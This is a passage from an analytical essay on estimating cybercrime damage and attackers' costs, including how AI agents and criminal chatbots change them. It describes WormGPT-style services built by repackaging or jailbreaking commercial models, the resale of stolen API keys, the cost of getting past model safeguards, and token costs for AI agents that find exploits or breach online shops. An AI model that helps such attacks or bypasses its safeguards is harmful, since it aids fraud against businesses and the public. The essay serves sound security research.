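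Where there are no records, researchers can sometimes use accounts from people who did the work. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti of the non-profit research organisation GovAI, estimates the revenue of compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia, where gangs force trafficked people to run online scams. Workers who got out have reported quotas of $25,000 to $50,000 a month. If 370,000 to 500,000 people all met such quotas, the gangs would take in $111 billion to $300 billion a year. Lukosiute and colleagues think this is far too high, because the quotas may serve mainly to threaten workers. One woman who brought in over $30,000 a month said she was among her boss's highest earners.

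They then made a second estimate from the prices at which gangs sell workers to one another or release them for ransom, reasoning that a boss won't let a worker go for less than the worker would have earned him. This gives $0.7 billion to $35 billion a year, which doesn't overlap with the first range. The reasoning fails if a boss can cheaply traffic a replacement, since the price would then reflect the cost of the replacement rather than the worker's earnings. They guess that the true figure lies between the two ranges.

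### What victims lose

Most published figures on cybercrime measure its costs to victims. Anderson, Barton and colleagues wrote *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) at the request of the British Ministry of Defence, because sceptics thought earlier studies had exaggerated the problem. They separated victims' direct losses from indirect costs and from the cost of defence.

Richard Clayton, one of the team, later summarised the results per person (Clayton, 2020). Tax and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars, frauds that had moved online, such as bank fraud, cost tens of dollars, and crimes that did not exist before computers cost about ten cents. Defence cost about $100.

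People were spending far more on protection than the new kinds of cybercriminal were taking from them. In an extreme case, the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam campaign brought in perhaps $3.5 million a year, while fighting spam was a multi-billion-dollar industry. An estimate of the cost of cybercrime that includes defence can therefore change for reasons unrelated to attackers. If companies read about AI hacking and double their security budgets, the estimate rises even if nobody attacks them.

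Seven years later, a slightly different team repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). By then, victim surveys in several countries had established that about half of all property crime was online. That had been a guess in 2012, as the team wrote in *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* on Light Blue Touchpaper. Smartphones had replaced PCs and many services had moved to the cloud, yet Clayton says the results were much the same. Payment fraud had doubled, but Schneier (2019), in *The Cost of Cybercrime*, reports from Clayton's talk that credit card sales had grown even faster. Fraud per dollar spent had therefore fallen, so the rising dollar total alone was a misleading measure of how risky card payments were.

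### How one answer can make a billion dollars

Many loss estimates depend on surveys, which are very bad at measuring losses. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why. The title refers to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male partners. The true averages must be equal if there are as many men as women, but a few men claim enormous numbers, which accounts for most of the gap.

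Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey in a country of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so every dollar of reported loss adds $200,000 to the national estimate. Nineteen respondents report losing $200 each, which adds $760 million in total, and one reports losing $50,000, which adds $10 billion. If that one person really lost $5,000 and typed an extra zero, the published estimate is $10.76 billion when it should be $1.76 billion.

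Underreporting can't offset this, because nobody can report a loss below zero. A respondent who forgets a $200 loss lowers the estimate by only $40 million. The errors therefore push the total upwards, and a larger sample doesn't help much if a fixed share of people exaggerate. When only 1% of people have suffered a crime and another 1% falsely claim to have, as many as half of the reported cases may be invented.

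A few survey answers can shift official loss estimates by billions of dollars. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) estimated that identity theft cost $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. In the 2006 survey, the FTC excluded two answers, out of nearly 5,000, that would have added $37.3 billion. Including them would have raised the 2006 estimate to about $53 billion, close to the other years, so the apparent drop and recovery may have come entirely from the decision to exclude them.

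Florêncio and Herley suggest comparing the mean loss with the median, the loss of the person in the middle. In one set of complaints to the FBI, the mean was $5,580 and the median $575, so a small number of people accounted for nearly all the money. They would discard any estimate reported without both figures, and they conclude that nobody should put any faith in the cybercrime surveys of the time. That seems too harsh for surveys that only measure how many people have been victims, because one strange answer counts no more than any other.

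### From one survey to the whole world

Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of annual damage, 20 of which they had to derive from other people's data. Published totals ran from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. The largest figures they examined closely came from economic models that RAND published in 2018, one of which reached $22.5 trillion, or about 22% of the world economy. These models estimate potential rather than actual damage. One of them treated every asset, including cornfields, as exposed to cyberattack.

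Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It consists of $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and repairs for businesses and other organisations, and $100 billion in spending on defence. They preferred large random surveys of victims to crime reports because most victims never report the crime.

The business figure is extrapolated from a survey in several steps. In a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those had suffered some harm from it. The worst incident cost each harmed business £8,260 on average, or about $726 when averaged over all British businesses, harmed or not. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this to allow for other incidents, multiply it by 1.43 million British businesses, add 80% for the public sector and multiply by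 32 to scale from Britain to the world. The result is about $180 billion, which they round up.

The tripling is their own judgement, as they acknowledge. If only the worst incident cost anything, the total would be $60 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks an affected business experiences each year were equally bad, it would be $1.2 trillion. The survey also got cost figures from fewer than 80 large businesses, so including or missing one giant company could change the average a great deal. Florêncio and Herley described the same problem in much weaker surveys.

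The figure for individuals comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults that covered six crimes. To account for other crimes, the review divides by the share of all cybercrime that those six represent. It uses 30%, the share from older data, although it gives the share as 14% in 2024. Dividing by 14% would raise individual losses from about $200 billion to about $440 billion and the overall total to roughly $740 billion, which is still within the wide range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

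### Which methods could pick up an effect of AI?

By the review's estimate, if AI increased cybercrime damage by only about 20%, it would add $100 billion a year. Some AI companies have treated that amount as catastrophic in their safety policies. Lukosiute and colleagues don't think anyone could detect such an increase in the totals.

Reported losses can understate the level of cybercrime and still show its trend, but only if victims report a steady share of their losses, and nobody knows that they do. The head of the FBI's complaint centre put the reporting rate at 10% to 12% in 2016. A rise from 10% to 12% would increase reported losses by 20% even if true losses stayed the same.

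Loss figures have the advantage of being published every year by both the FBI and the British government. But losses can rise or fall without any change in the attacker's cost, and they show up only after the harm, so even a perfect measure of them would not be a leading indicator.

Researchers who infiltrate a botnet can measure its success rate and revenue per success, and AI might change both by writing more persuasive messages. They could repeat the measurement for as long as they kept their access, but small changes would be hard to detect. A 20% higher success rate in Storm's campaign would have meant about 34 sales instead of 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have a good chance of detecting an increase of that size, researchers would need more than 400 sales in each period, which would take about 15 times as many emails.

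Test purchases are the easiest method to repeat. Levchenko and colleagues spent no more than $277 with any one seller, and a team could place new orders every month. This would show whether sellers were finding new banks or new ways to take payment, and so whether payment was becoming less of a bottleneck. It would reveal little about AI's effect if, as seems likely, AI mostly makes the other stages cheaper. The method also works only for criminals who sell to the public, which leaves out ransomware gangs and most hackers.

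Of these methods, only internal records measure the attacker's cost with any completeness, and researchers obtain them by chance. Criminals continuously publish the prices they charge each other, but the retail price of sending spam was at least 20 times what Storm's operators could have afforded to pay.

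## What do prices in criminal markets reveal?

Criminals who sell to strangers have to advertise, so researchers can follow their prices without infiltrating a gang. The cheapest method is scraping, in which a program copies listings from forums and marketplaces. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) collected 13,353 listings from nine underground sites and found 25 chatbots aimed at criminals.

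Researchers have to make test purchases to find out what a buyer gets for the asking price. Lin's team also tried to buy the chatbots, and three sellers took the money and sent nothing. Since 2019, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence has run a yearly test in which it buys fake engagement for posts it created and checks how much the platforms remove. In a few markets, buyers publish prices too. For example, brokers of unknown software flaws have posted lists of what they will pay.

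An advertised price is only what a seller hopes to get. In 2008 the security company Symantec found stolen card numbers on sale for a total of $163 million. Assuming a typical fraud loss of $350 per card, it put their potential value at $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, objected that nobody knew how many cards had sold. If a quarter sold and the buyers doubled their money, the fraud would come to about $82 million, and they thought even that was high.

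Average asking prices also tend to be too high, because reasonably priced items sell and their listings may come down, while overpriced ones stay up. Listings can also stay online after a service has shut down, so a program that scrapes them can keep recording prices for services that no longer exist. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 chatbot listings were still online, but only four of the nine chatbots that Lin and colleagues had obtained still worked.

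### Gold for the price of silver

In the chat channels where criminals traded in the 2000s, sellers asked between $0.50 and $12 for a stolen card number, even if the card had thousands of dollars available. Herley and Florêncio start their paper with these prices, which are puzzling because a thief who could get at the money wouldn't sell the number for so little, and even one who needed help should have been able to find a partner willing to take less than 99% of it.

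Herley and Florêncio argue that prices are low because buyers cannot judge quality. The seller knows whether a card number is real and how many other people have already bought it, but the buyer finds out only after paying. Traders use the word "ripper" for someone who takes the money and delivers nothing. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers posted failed an arithmetic check that every genuine number passes.

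The economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how this problem can destroy a market. Suppose stolen accounts are worth between $0 and $100 to the thieves who hold them, spread evenly over that range, and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $60, only thieves who value their accounts at less than $60 will sell. The average account on offer is then worth $30 to its seller and $45 to a buyer, so no sensible buyer pays $60. If the price drops to $45, thieves withdraw the better accounts, and the average one left is worth about $34 to a buyer. At any price, the average account on offer is worth less than that price to a buyer, so nobody trades, even though every account is worth more to a buyer than to the thief who has it.

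Real markets don't collapse completely, and Herley and Florêncio estimated how much cheating the card prices implied. If a card could yield $350 of fraud but banks stop 90% of it, a genuine number is worth $35 on average. If buyers pay $3.50 per number and expect to double their money, the average number on sale must be worth $7, which implies that one in five is genuine. For every 1,000 numbers sold, rippers would collect $2,800 and the thieves with real cards would collect $700.

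This result depends heavily on the guess about how much fraud banks stop. If they stop 98%, a genuine number is worth $7, and the same $3.50 price implies no cheating.

Changes in cheating can also move the advertised price without changing what criminals pay per genuine number. If the share of genuine numbers rose from 20% to 40%, buyers could pay $7 instead of $3.50 and still double their money. The advertised price would double, but buyers would still spend $17.50 per genuine number.

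Criminals can avoid rippers by sticking to partners who have delivered before. Herley and Florêncio therefore expect the profitable business to happen inside gangs and alliances, and the open channels to attract beginners, cheats and people with goods that are easy to steal but hard to turn into money. If they are right, researchers can learn little about the costs of the most successful criminals from prices in the open channels.

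### Supply or demand?

Even in an honest market, a price can fall for more than one reason. In a hypothetical example, spammers buy fake accounts in batches of a thousand. At $40 a batch, they buy 1,000 batches a month. For every dollar the price rises, buyers want 25 fewer batches and sellers offer 25 more. The table shows the new price and sales after each of four changes.

| What changes | New price per batch | Batches sold per month |
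|---|---|---|
| Accounts become $20 a batch cheaper to make | $30 | 1,250 |
| Buyers want 500 fewer batches at any given price | $30 | 750 |
| A new defence adds $20 a batch to sellers' costs | $50 | 750 |
| Buyers want 500 more batches at any given price | $50 | 1,250 |

A fall to $30 can accompany either a boom or a slump in fake accounts. Someone who saw only the price could think the cost of spamming had collapsed when spammers had actually lost interest. A rise to $50 could mean that defences are working or that more people want to attack.

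The price also changes by less than the cost. In the first row, sellers' costs fall by $20 but the price falls by only $10, because the last batches needed to meet the extra demand cost more to make. If sellers could make any number of batches at the same cost, the price would fall by the full $20.

AI could plausibly make accounts cheaper to create and also attract more buyers. If the first and last changes in the table happened together, the price would stay at $40 while sales rose by half, to 1,500 batches, so a researcher tracking only the price would miss the increase.

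With sales figures, researchers could tell whether a price changed because of supply or demand, but criminals rarely publish them. Researchers can instead look for an outside shock that affects only one side of the market. For example, if a platform suddenly blocks a cheap way of making accounts, sellers' costs rise while buyers want as many accounts as before, so any jump in price probably comes from supply.

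### Fake accounts

The best price data come from the market for fake social media and email accounts, which spammers and scammers need in bulk. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The sellers filled 140 of the team's 144 orders, 70% of them within a day. This market was far more reliable than the card market that Herley and Florêncio described, probably because a buyer can test an account by logging in. Even so, eight sellers tried to pass off duplicates, and one tried to sell the team the same 1,000 accounts three times.

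The median price was four cents an account, and individual sellers hardly changed their prices. Price differences between types of account were more informative. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand on average, against $30 for those without, so this simple check seems to have raised the price by more than half. Sellers offered phone-verified Facebook accounts for $0.45 to $1.50 each, against $0.10 for unverified ones, but the team had no permission to buy Facebook accounts and could not check that they were real.

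In spring 2013 Twitter used the team's findings to suspend an estimated 95% of the accounts that these sellers had registered, including unsold ones. The researchers immediately placed 16 new orders. Prices and delivery times had barely changed, but 90% of the accounts were already suspended when they arrived. When the researchers asked for replacements, one seller wrote that "all of the stock got suspended".

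At $40 per thousand, when 90% of accounts arrived dead, a buyer was paying $400 per thousand working ones. Two weeks later, 54% of new purchases arrived dead, so a thousand working accounts cost about $87. The suspension had therefore raised the real cost roughly tenfold, and after two weeks the cost was still about twice its old level. Advertised prices would not have shown the rise or the later fall, which Thomas and colleagues could see only because they kept buying accounts.

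A similar team, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014), had the opposite experience with Google accounts in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*. They tracked the prices of 14 sellers and bought 2,217 phone-verified accounts. All worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% within a month. Prices ranged from $85 to $500 per thousand accounts.

During the study, the price of the cheaper accounts fell by 30% to 40% because, according to Google's records, sellers had found a supply of free internet phone numbers. From October to January, accounts verified with these numbers made up 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled for abuse. In January Google blocked some of the numbers and restricted the rest, and prices returned to their earlier level. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, 12% used the phone company behind most of the free numbers,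 down from 80%.

This is strong evidence that the price followed the sellers' costs. A new, cheaper method appeared in Google's records when the price was low, and the price recovered once Google blocked that method. Weaker demand could also explain the fall, but then demand would have to have recovered by coincidence when Google acted. Thomas and colleagues recommend using prices as an early warning that defences are failing. Buyers have to get accounts before they can abuse them, so the price can change before the victims notice anything.

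The fall in price could serve as a warning because the product was simple, the researchers had checked that it worked, and Google could compare the price with its own records. Few other criminal goods meet these conditions.

### A daily index

The largest collection of account prices is now the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. It records the daily price of an SMS verification, in which a seller uses a phone number to receive the code that a platform sends to each new user. The index covers more than 500 platforms in nearly every country. According to its *Methodology*, researchers identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic, and chose a handful that publish both prices and stock. A program collects the data, and the average gives more weight to sellers with more stock.

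Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost $4.93 on average in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID to buy one. If they are right, the price differences reflect sellers' costs and roughly measure how much a SIM card rule hinders fraud.

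Quality varies widely between sellers. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time. If both charged $0.26, a working verification would cost $1.24 from the first and at most $0.29 from the second. The index also includes at least one seller suspected of using virtual numbers, which platforms can block more easily than physical SIM cards. Because the average depends on stock, it can rise when a cheap seller runs low, even if no seller changes its prices.

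The University of Cambridge team also examined prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the team found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so anyone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number, while a Facebook account from another country works just as well as a local one. The team therefore thinks that influence campaigns raised demand for local numbers.

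The contrast between platforms makes this the most likely explanation. But Telegram and WhatsApp might also have tightened their checks before elections, which would raise prices by reducing supply. The index's stock figures can't separate the two effects, because stocks fall both when people buy more and when sellers produce less. If the researchers are right about demand, the higher prices were a sign that more people were attempting manipulation, not that it was getting harder.

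The same problem could arise with AI. A language model can write posts for a fake account but can't supply the SIM card that verifies it. If AI makes the posts almost free, more people may want to run fake accounts, which could raise the price of verifications. This index would then rise even though propaganda had become cheaper to produce.

A new British law could make it easier to separate the effects of supply and demand on prices. In April 2025 Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, large banks of SIM cards that sellers use to verify accounts. The researchers say the index can track the law's effects once it is in force. A lasting rise in British prices, with no similar rise in neighbouring countries, would suggest that the law had made verifications more expensive to supply.

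### Unknown software flaws

At the expensive end of the market, governments and criminals buy exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws that have no public fix yet. The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) drew on records of more than 200 such exploits spanning 14 years. After finding a flaw, the developers took a median of 22 days to produce a fully working exploit. Other companies told RAND that finding the flaw took between two weeks and about a month.

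A month of searching and 22 days of development come to about 300 working hours, or $30,000 in labour at an assumed $100 an hour. This estimate leaves out searches that find nothing. Another team told RAND that each of its researchers completed about four working exploits a year. At the same wage, a 2,000-hour year costs $200,000, so each exploit costs about $50,000 in labour. This second estimate is closer to the cost per success because it includes the researcher's unproductive months.

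An exploit's price can be very different from the cost of finding or developing it. Ablon and Bogart write that the buyer often decides what an exploit is worth, regardless of how long it took to find or develop. One firm told them that it charged three to five times the prices on the public list of Zerodium, a company that bought exploits. Part of the gap may be a seller's margin, since Zerodium listed what it would pay researchers, not what its customers would pay. Anyone who used the list to track this firm's prices would have underestimated them by a factor of at least three.

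If the price of an exploit depends mostly on scarcity and the buyer's needs, AI could halve the labour needed to produce one without making it much cheaper to buy. The price would fall only when enough sellers had the new tools and started to undercut one another. A would-be attacker who used AI to find a flaw without a broker would benefit immediately, but broker prices would be slow to reflect this.

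Prices could also fall because defenders are doing well. The exploits in RAND's data remained usable for an average of 6.9 years before someone disclosed the flaw, and in a typical year outsiders found and disclosed about 6% of those still secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that the dataset is small and may be unusual. If software companies use AI to find and repair the same flaws within months, exploits will stop working much sooner and buyers should offer less for them. Prices would then drop, as they would if AI had made exploits cheaper to produce, but attackers would be worse off.

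### Chatbots for criminals

Criminals also sell AI itself. In 2023, Lin and colleagues found 25 listings for 14 services, with names like WormGPT, FraudGPT and EscapeGPT, that were advertised as able to write malicious software, phishing emails or scam websites. Prices ran from about $5 to $199 a month. Charybdis, a conventional worm, cost $399, and the team concluded that the chatbots were a more economical option.

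That comparison is weak because the worm is a finished product, while someone who buys a month's access to a chatbot still has to turn what it writes into a working attack. The price also bore little relation to the cost of building an AI model, since most of the services whose workings the team could identify ran on someone else's model. BadGPT and XXXGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used older OpenAI models and stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024.

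Customers were therefore paying mostly for packaging. A seller found a public model that would answer harmful requests, or a way to make one do so, and charged for access. The markup could be large, because buyers often didn't know what they were getting. They could also have got the same kinds of harmful material for free from 198 chatbots that the team found on two public hosting sites. When EscapeGPT's seller advertised a lower price than WormGPT's, the saving came from competition between resellers and didn't require any model to become cheaper or more capable.

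Lin and colleagues could trace the income of only one service, WormGPT. Two cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 in 84 payments between July and September 2023. The researchers report that the amounts fitted the advertised prices, but the averages look odd against a listed price of €109 a month. The 27 Bitcoin payments averaged almost $1,000, and the 57 Ethereum payments about $27. WormGPT was also one of three services that took the researchers' money and sent nothing, and other customers made the same complaint. Some of the $28,325 may therefore have come from buyers who received nothing.

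The market was bigger by 2026 but no more orderly. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that most services still rely on repackaged commercial or open-weight models. It describes entry-level memberships that start at a few dozen dollars and professional systems that can cost thousands, but warns that prices are "indicative, not definitive" because of fraud, takedowns and frequent changes of name. Rapid7 is a security company that sells protection against these threats, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger, but it describes many of the products as hype.

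Product names are not a reliable way to track prices over time. WormGPT's creator shut it down in August 2023, and according to Rapid7, the later services called WormGPT share no code with it. Some are simple interfaces to commercial models such as Grok. A price series for "WormGPT" from 2023 to 2026 would therefore combine unrelated products. Sources also disagree about the price of the same product in the same year. Rapid7 says FraudGPT cost a few hundred dollars a month when it appeared in mid-2023, while Lin and colleagues list it at €90.

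Many criminals don't use this market. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026) that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models require a lot of expertise and computing power. The price of a criminal chatbot is irrelevant to a hacker who can get what they need from an ordinary subscription.

### Stolen access to AI

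Criminals can buy access to a model from a thief instead of from its developer. Rapid7 found forum sellers offering stolen AI accounts and describes the abuse of stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model and charge the owner's account. The buyer can use a leading model without giving the developer their name, and the victim pays for the usage.

The price of a stolen key depends mostly on how easy it was to steal and how long it is likely to keep working, and has little to do with what the developer spends on running the model. Rippers are a problem here too, because they can sell the same key to several buyers, who then drain the same credit. Rapid7 regards this trade as an overlooked part of the market but gives no figures for resale prices or volumes, so it is hard to know how much the trade lowers attackers' costs.

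Estimates based on a developer's price list could be much higher than what an attacker pays. Suppose a key with $1,000 of usage left sells for $100, and half of all such keys don't work. A buyer then spends $200 on average for each $1,000 of tokens. If the buyer uses all of those tokens in an attack, its estimated cost at list prices would be $1,000, five times what the attacker paid.

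## What does an AI-run attack cost now?

When an AI agent does the hacking, much of the attacker's cost is spending on tokens. Researchers can measure that spending in their own tests and can sometimes estimate it for criminals. The figures they have published since 2025 work out to between 25 cents and about $100,000 per success. The range is this wide because some tasks were far harder than others, and because the researchers counted different things as a success and left out different expenses.

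### Flaws that somebody has already found

Many companies and software projects pay rewards, known as bug bounties, to outsiders who report security flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt 25 real pieces of software containing 40 flaws that had earned such rewards, most worth between $40 and $30,485. It gave eight AI agents two attacking tasks, with up to three attempts at each flaw. In the easier task, the agent received the original report on the flaw and had to write a working exploit. In the harder one, it received the software without the report and had to find a flaw and exploit it.

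Exploits cost very little when the agent has the report. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 exploited 22 of the 40 flaws for $5.49, or 25 cents each. The most successful agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited 27 for $63.18, or $2.34 each. It cost about nine times as much per exploit, so an attacker would choose it only if five more exploits were worth an extra $58.

Without the report, the GPT-4.1 agent spent $44 and found nothing, so it had no cost per success. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did best, finding five flaws with the o3 model for about $123, or roughly $25 each. The team's own agent spent $368 running the same model and found nothing. The program that connects a model to its tools can evidently matter as much as the model, so a cost quoted for "o3" alone would mean little.

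The $25 is an estimate. OpenAI's billing page showed only a total for Codex, so the team divided that total among the tasks in the proportions it had measured for its own agents. The test was also easier than real hacking in one respect, because every piece of software contained at least one flaw that a person had already found, whereas a criminal also pays for attempts on software where there is nothing to find. But the scoring would have missed many real flaws that nobody had reported before.

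Defence was cheap too. When Codex was given the report on each flaw, it fixed 36 of the 40 for $45, or $1.24 each. That price excludes the cost of finding the flaws and the time people would need to check the repairs.

### Searches that may find nothing

A smart contract is a program on a public blockchain that holds and moves cryptocurrency without anyone's approval. A flaw in one can let a thief take the money directly, so researchers can put a dollar value on the flaw. In October 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, ran AI agents against 2,849 recently launched contracts that had no known flaws. They used a simulated copy of the blockchain, so no real money moved.

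Running an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The agent found two flaws it could exploit, worth $3,694 together. The cost per exploitable flaw was $1,738, more than 1,400 times the cost per attempt. Each flaw was worth $1,847 on average, which left an average profit of $109.

That profit depended on the larger flaw, which accounted for about $2,500 of the total. Without it, the search would have lost nearly $2,300. Because the search succeeded only twice, the true cost per success on contracts like these could plausibly be anywhere from about $500 to $14,000. The gain also depended on timing, since the larger flaw would have yielded almost $19,000 in June, when the contract's tokens were backed by the most money. A real thief exploited the smaller flaw four days after the agent found it and took about $1,000, so a criminal running this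 search would have been competing with other criminals.

The smart contract search suggests that criminals still need to choose their targets carefully, although Goldman (2026), in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, writes that they no longer do if an agent can probe a system for a few dollars. Xiao and colleagues started with more than 9.4 million contracts and kept only those that met conditions such as having published source code and at least $1,000 available for trading. At $1.22 each, checking all 9.4 million would have cost about $11.5 million. Even with the list cut to 2,849, the agent barely broke even.

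Xiao and colleagues call their costs a rough upper bound, because an attacker could use better filters to skip more of the contracts with no exploitable flaw. This is reasonable for the token bill, but that bill leaves out the work of building the agent and designing the filters, which an attacker would need to do or get from somebody else.

The cost per success also leaves out how much each success brings in. In a separate test on contracts that real thieves had already robbed, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both exploited the same flaw. GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated funds, while Opus 4.5 looked for everything else the flaw affected and took $3.5 million. If each had used $100 of tokens, their cost per success would have been the same, even though Opus 4.5 took about three times as much.

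### The NorForge campaign

In these tests, the researchers chose the targets and nobody defended them. The Chinese-speaking hacker Fagerland observed was attacking companies that had their normal defences running, so that campaign is the best public evidence of what AI-run intrusions cost in practice. From 25 September 2026, the hacker's agents targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. According to the Reuters story in Claims Journal, they appeared to use a mix of Anthropic's Claude Code and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

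Fagerland's estimate of the token bill works out to about $4 per attempt and $50 per breach. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives a cost of around $5 per project, and a project is normally one target. At that rate, 1,200 targets would cost about $6,000, or $60 per breach. Both figures come from NorForge's research, so their agreement only checks the arithmetic.

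The number of breaches is uncertain because it seems to rest largely on the agents' own records of their progress. Only four companies confirmed an incident: Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses. The engine maker Cummins said it was investigating a report of one, and the other companies did not reply. If a fifth of the recorded successes were false, the cost per breach would be $62.50.

If every attempt had lasted 23 hours, like a typical successful one, the hacker would have paid about 18 cents an hour for the agents' work. But the failed attempts may well have ended sooner, in which case the successful ones used more than the $4 average in tokens and the failed ones used less.

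The agents' work cost eighteen cents an hour and was of a fairly high standard. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched for related systems, found an exposed control panel and got in after hours of trial and error. Some of the techniques impressed Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades.

The $50 leaves out nearly everything except tokens. Fagerland's own account, *Inside Cairn*, published under his first name (Snorre, 2026), links 14 of the exposed control panels and more than 1,100 attack projects to the same Chinese-language operation, and describes extensive automation for feeding in new tasks. Somebody had to write that automation and rent the servers. *Inside Cairn* calls the operation a group, whereas Reuters describes a single hacker, so it is unclear how many people's time the total should include.

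According to the instructions in one typical task, software had confirmed before the first attempt that the targets were real shops that accepted orders and had substantial traffic. The hacker had therefore also paid to filter the list of targets, as Xiao and colleagues did with smart contracts. Without that filtering, the agents would have used tokens on dead sites and shops too small to be worth robbing.

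The table adds rough allowances for three of the missing costs. The first row comes from Fagerland, and the numbers in the other rows are invented.

| Cost | Assumption | Added to the campaign | Running total per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Fagerland's estimate | $5,000 | $50 |
| Operator's time | 60 hours at $50 an hour | $3,000 | $80 |
| Servers | 14 panels at $50 each | $700 | $87 |
| Risk of arrest | $10 per attempt | $12,000 | $207 |

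On these assumptions, tokens make up about a quarter of the attacker's cost. If they became free, the cost per breach would fall from $207 to $157. The risk of arrest makes up most of the total, but nobody knows how large it really is. A hacker who feels safe from foreign police might put it at zero, in which case tokens would make up more than half of the cost.

Even the $207 per breach excludes the cost of turning access into money. *Inside Cairn* concludes that the operation seemed aimed at gaining lasting access to shops and their payment systems, to make money from it later. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. If one breach in ten led to something the hacker could sell, each saleable breach would cost $2,070, plus the cost of finding a buyer and collecting the money.

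### Accounting errors

Some very low cost figures cover only the run that succeeded. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. One run found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. That run cost less than $50, but the thousand runs together cost nearly $20,000. The team notes that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

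The $20,000 search also produced several dozen other findings, so charging the whole amount to this one flaw would mislead in the other direction. If there were 36 others, the average cost per finding was about $540. An attacker who needs a flaw as serious as the one that crashes machines should expect to pay close to $20,000, but one who can use any of the findings pays a few hundred dollars for each.

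A hint can also give agents information they would otherwise only have in hindsight. Zhang and colleagues repeated their flaw-finding task, this time telling the agents which category of flaw to look for. The rewards attached to the flaws they found rose from $9,700 to $18,705, while total token spending fell slightly, to about $3.30 per agent for each flaw. But a real attacker wouldn't know the right category, and the standard list has nearly a thousand. Trying a hundred of them on one piece of software at $3.30 each would cost $330.

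Reported costs can leave out failed attempts when researchers report their most interesting results. Carlini and colleagues describe two exploits for known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. They had given the model a list of 100 known flaws. It picked out 40 as promising and built working exploits for more than half of those. If it succeeded with 22 of the 40 and each attempt cost $1,000, the average cost per working exploit was about $1,800, including the failures.

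The NorForge hacker may also have paid less than $5,000, because criminals can use stolen accounts. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that attackers broke into accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding platform, and spent the users' money. Some people lost as much as $1,700. Three losses of that size would have covered the NorForge token bill.

Developers give tokens away too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered up to $100 million in free usage credits to organisations that would use Mythos Preview to secure important software. A security team with these credits can run a large search for free, but the search uses as many tokens as it would if the team paid.

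Which price to use depends on the purpose. What the attacker paid determines whether the attack was profitable. For comparing attacks from year to year, the developer's list price is better, because it isn't affected by whether an attacker used a stolen account. The number of tokens is also worth recording, because it doesn't change when a developer changes its prices.

Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Forlini that some open-weight models are about as capable as closed ones and less expensive, but may be harder to set up. An attacker who switches to one saves money partly by using more skill, which a token bill doesn't include. Anyone who uses a commercial model may have to get past its safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found in July 2026 that the cost of doing so varied more than a hundredfold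 between models.

The most impressive comparisons are between the cost of AI and the cost of human experts. Goldman reports on a study by the security company Wiz and the AI security lab Irregular, in which agents solved nine out of ten hacking challenges modelled on real attacks. The agents completed challenges for under $50 in AI costs, compared with close to $100,000 for human researchers paid to find such flaws before criminals do. The AI was about 2,000 times cheaper.

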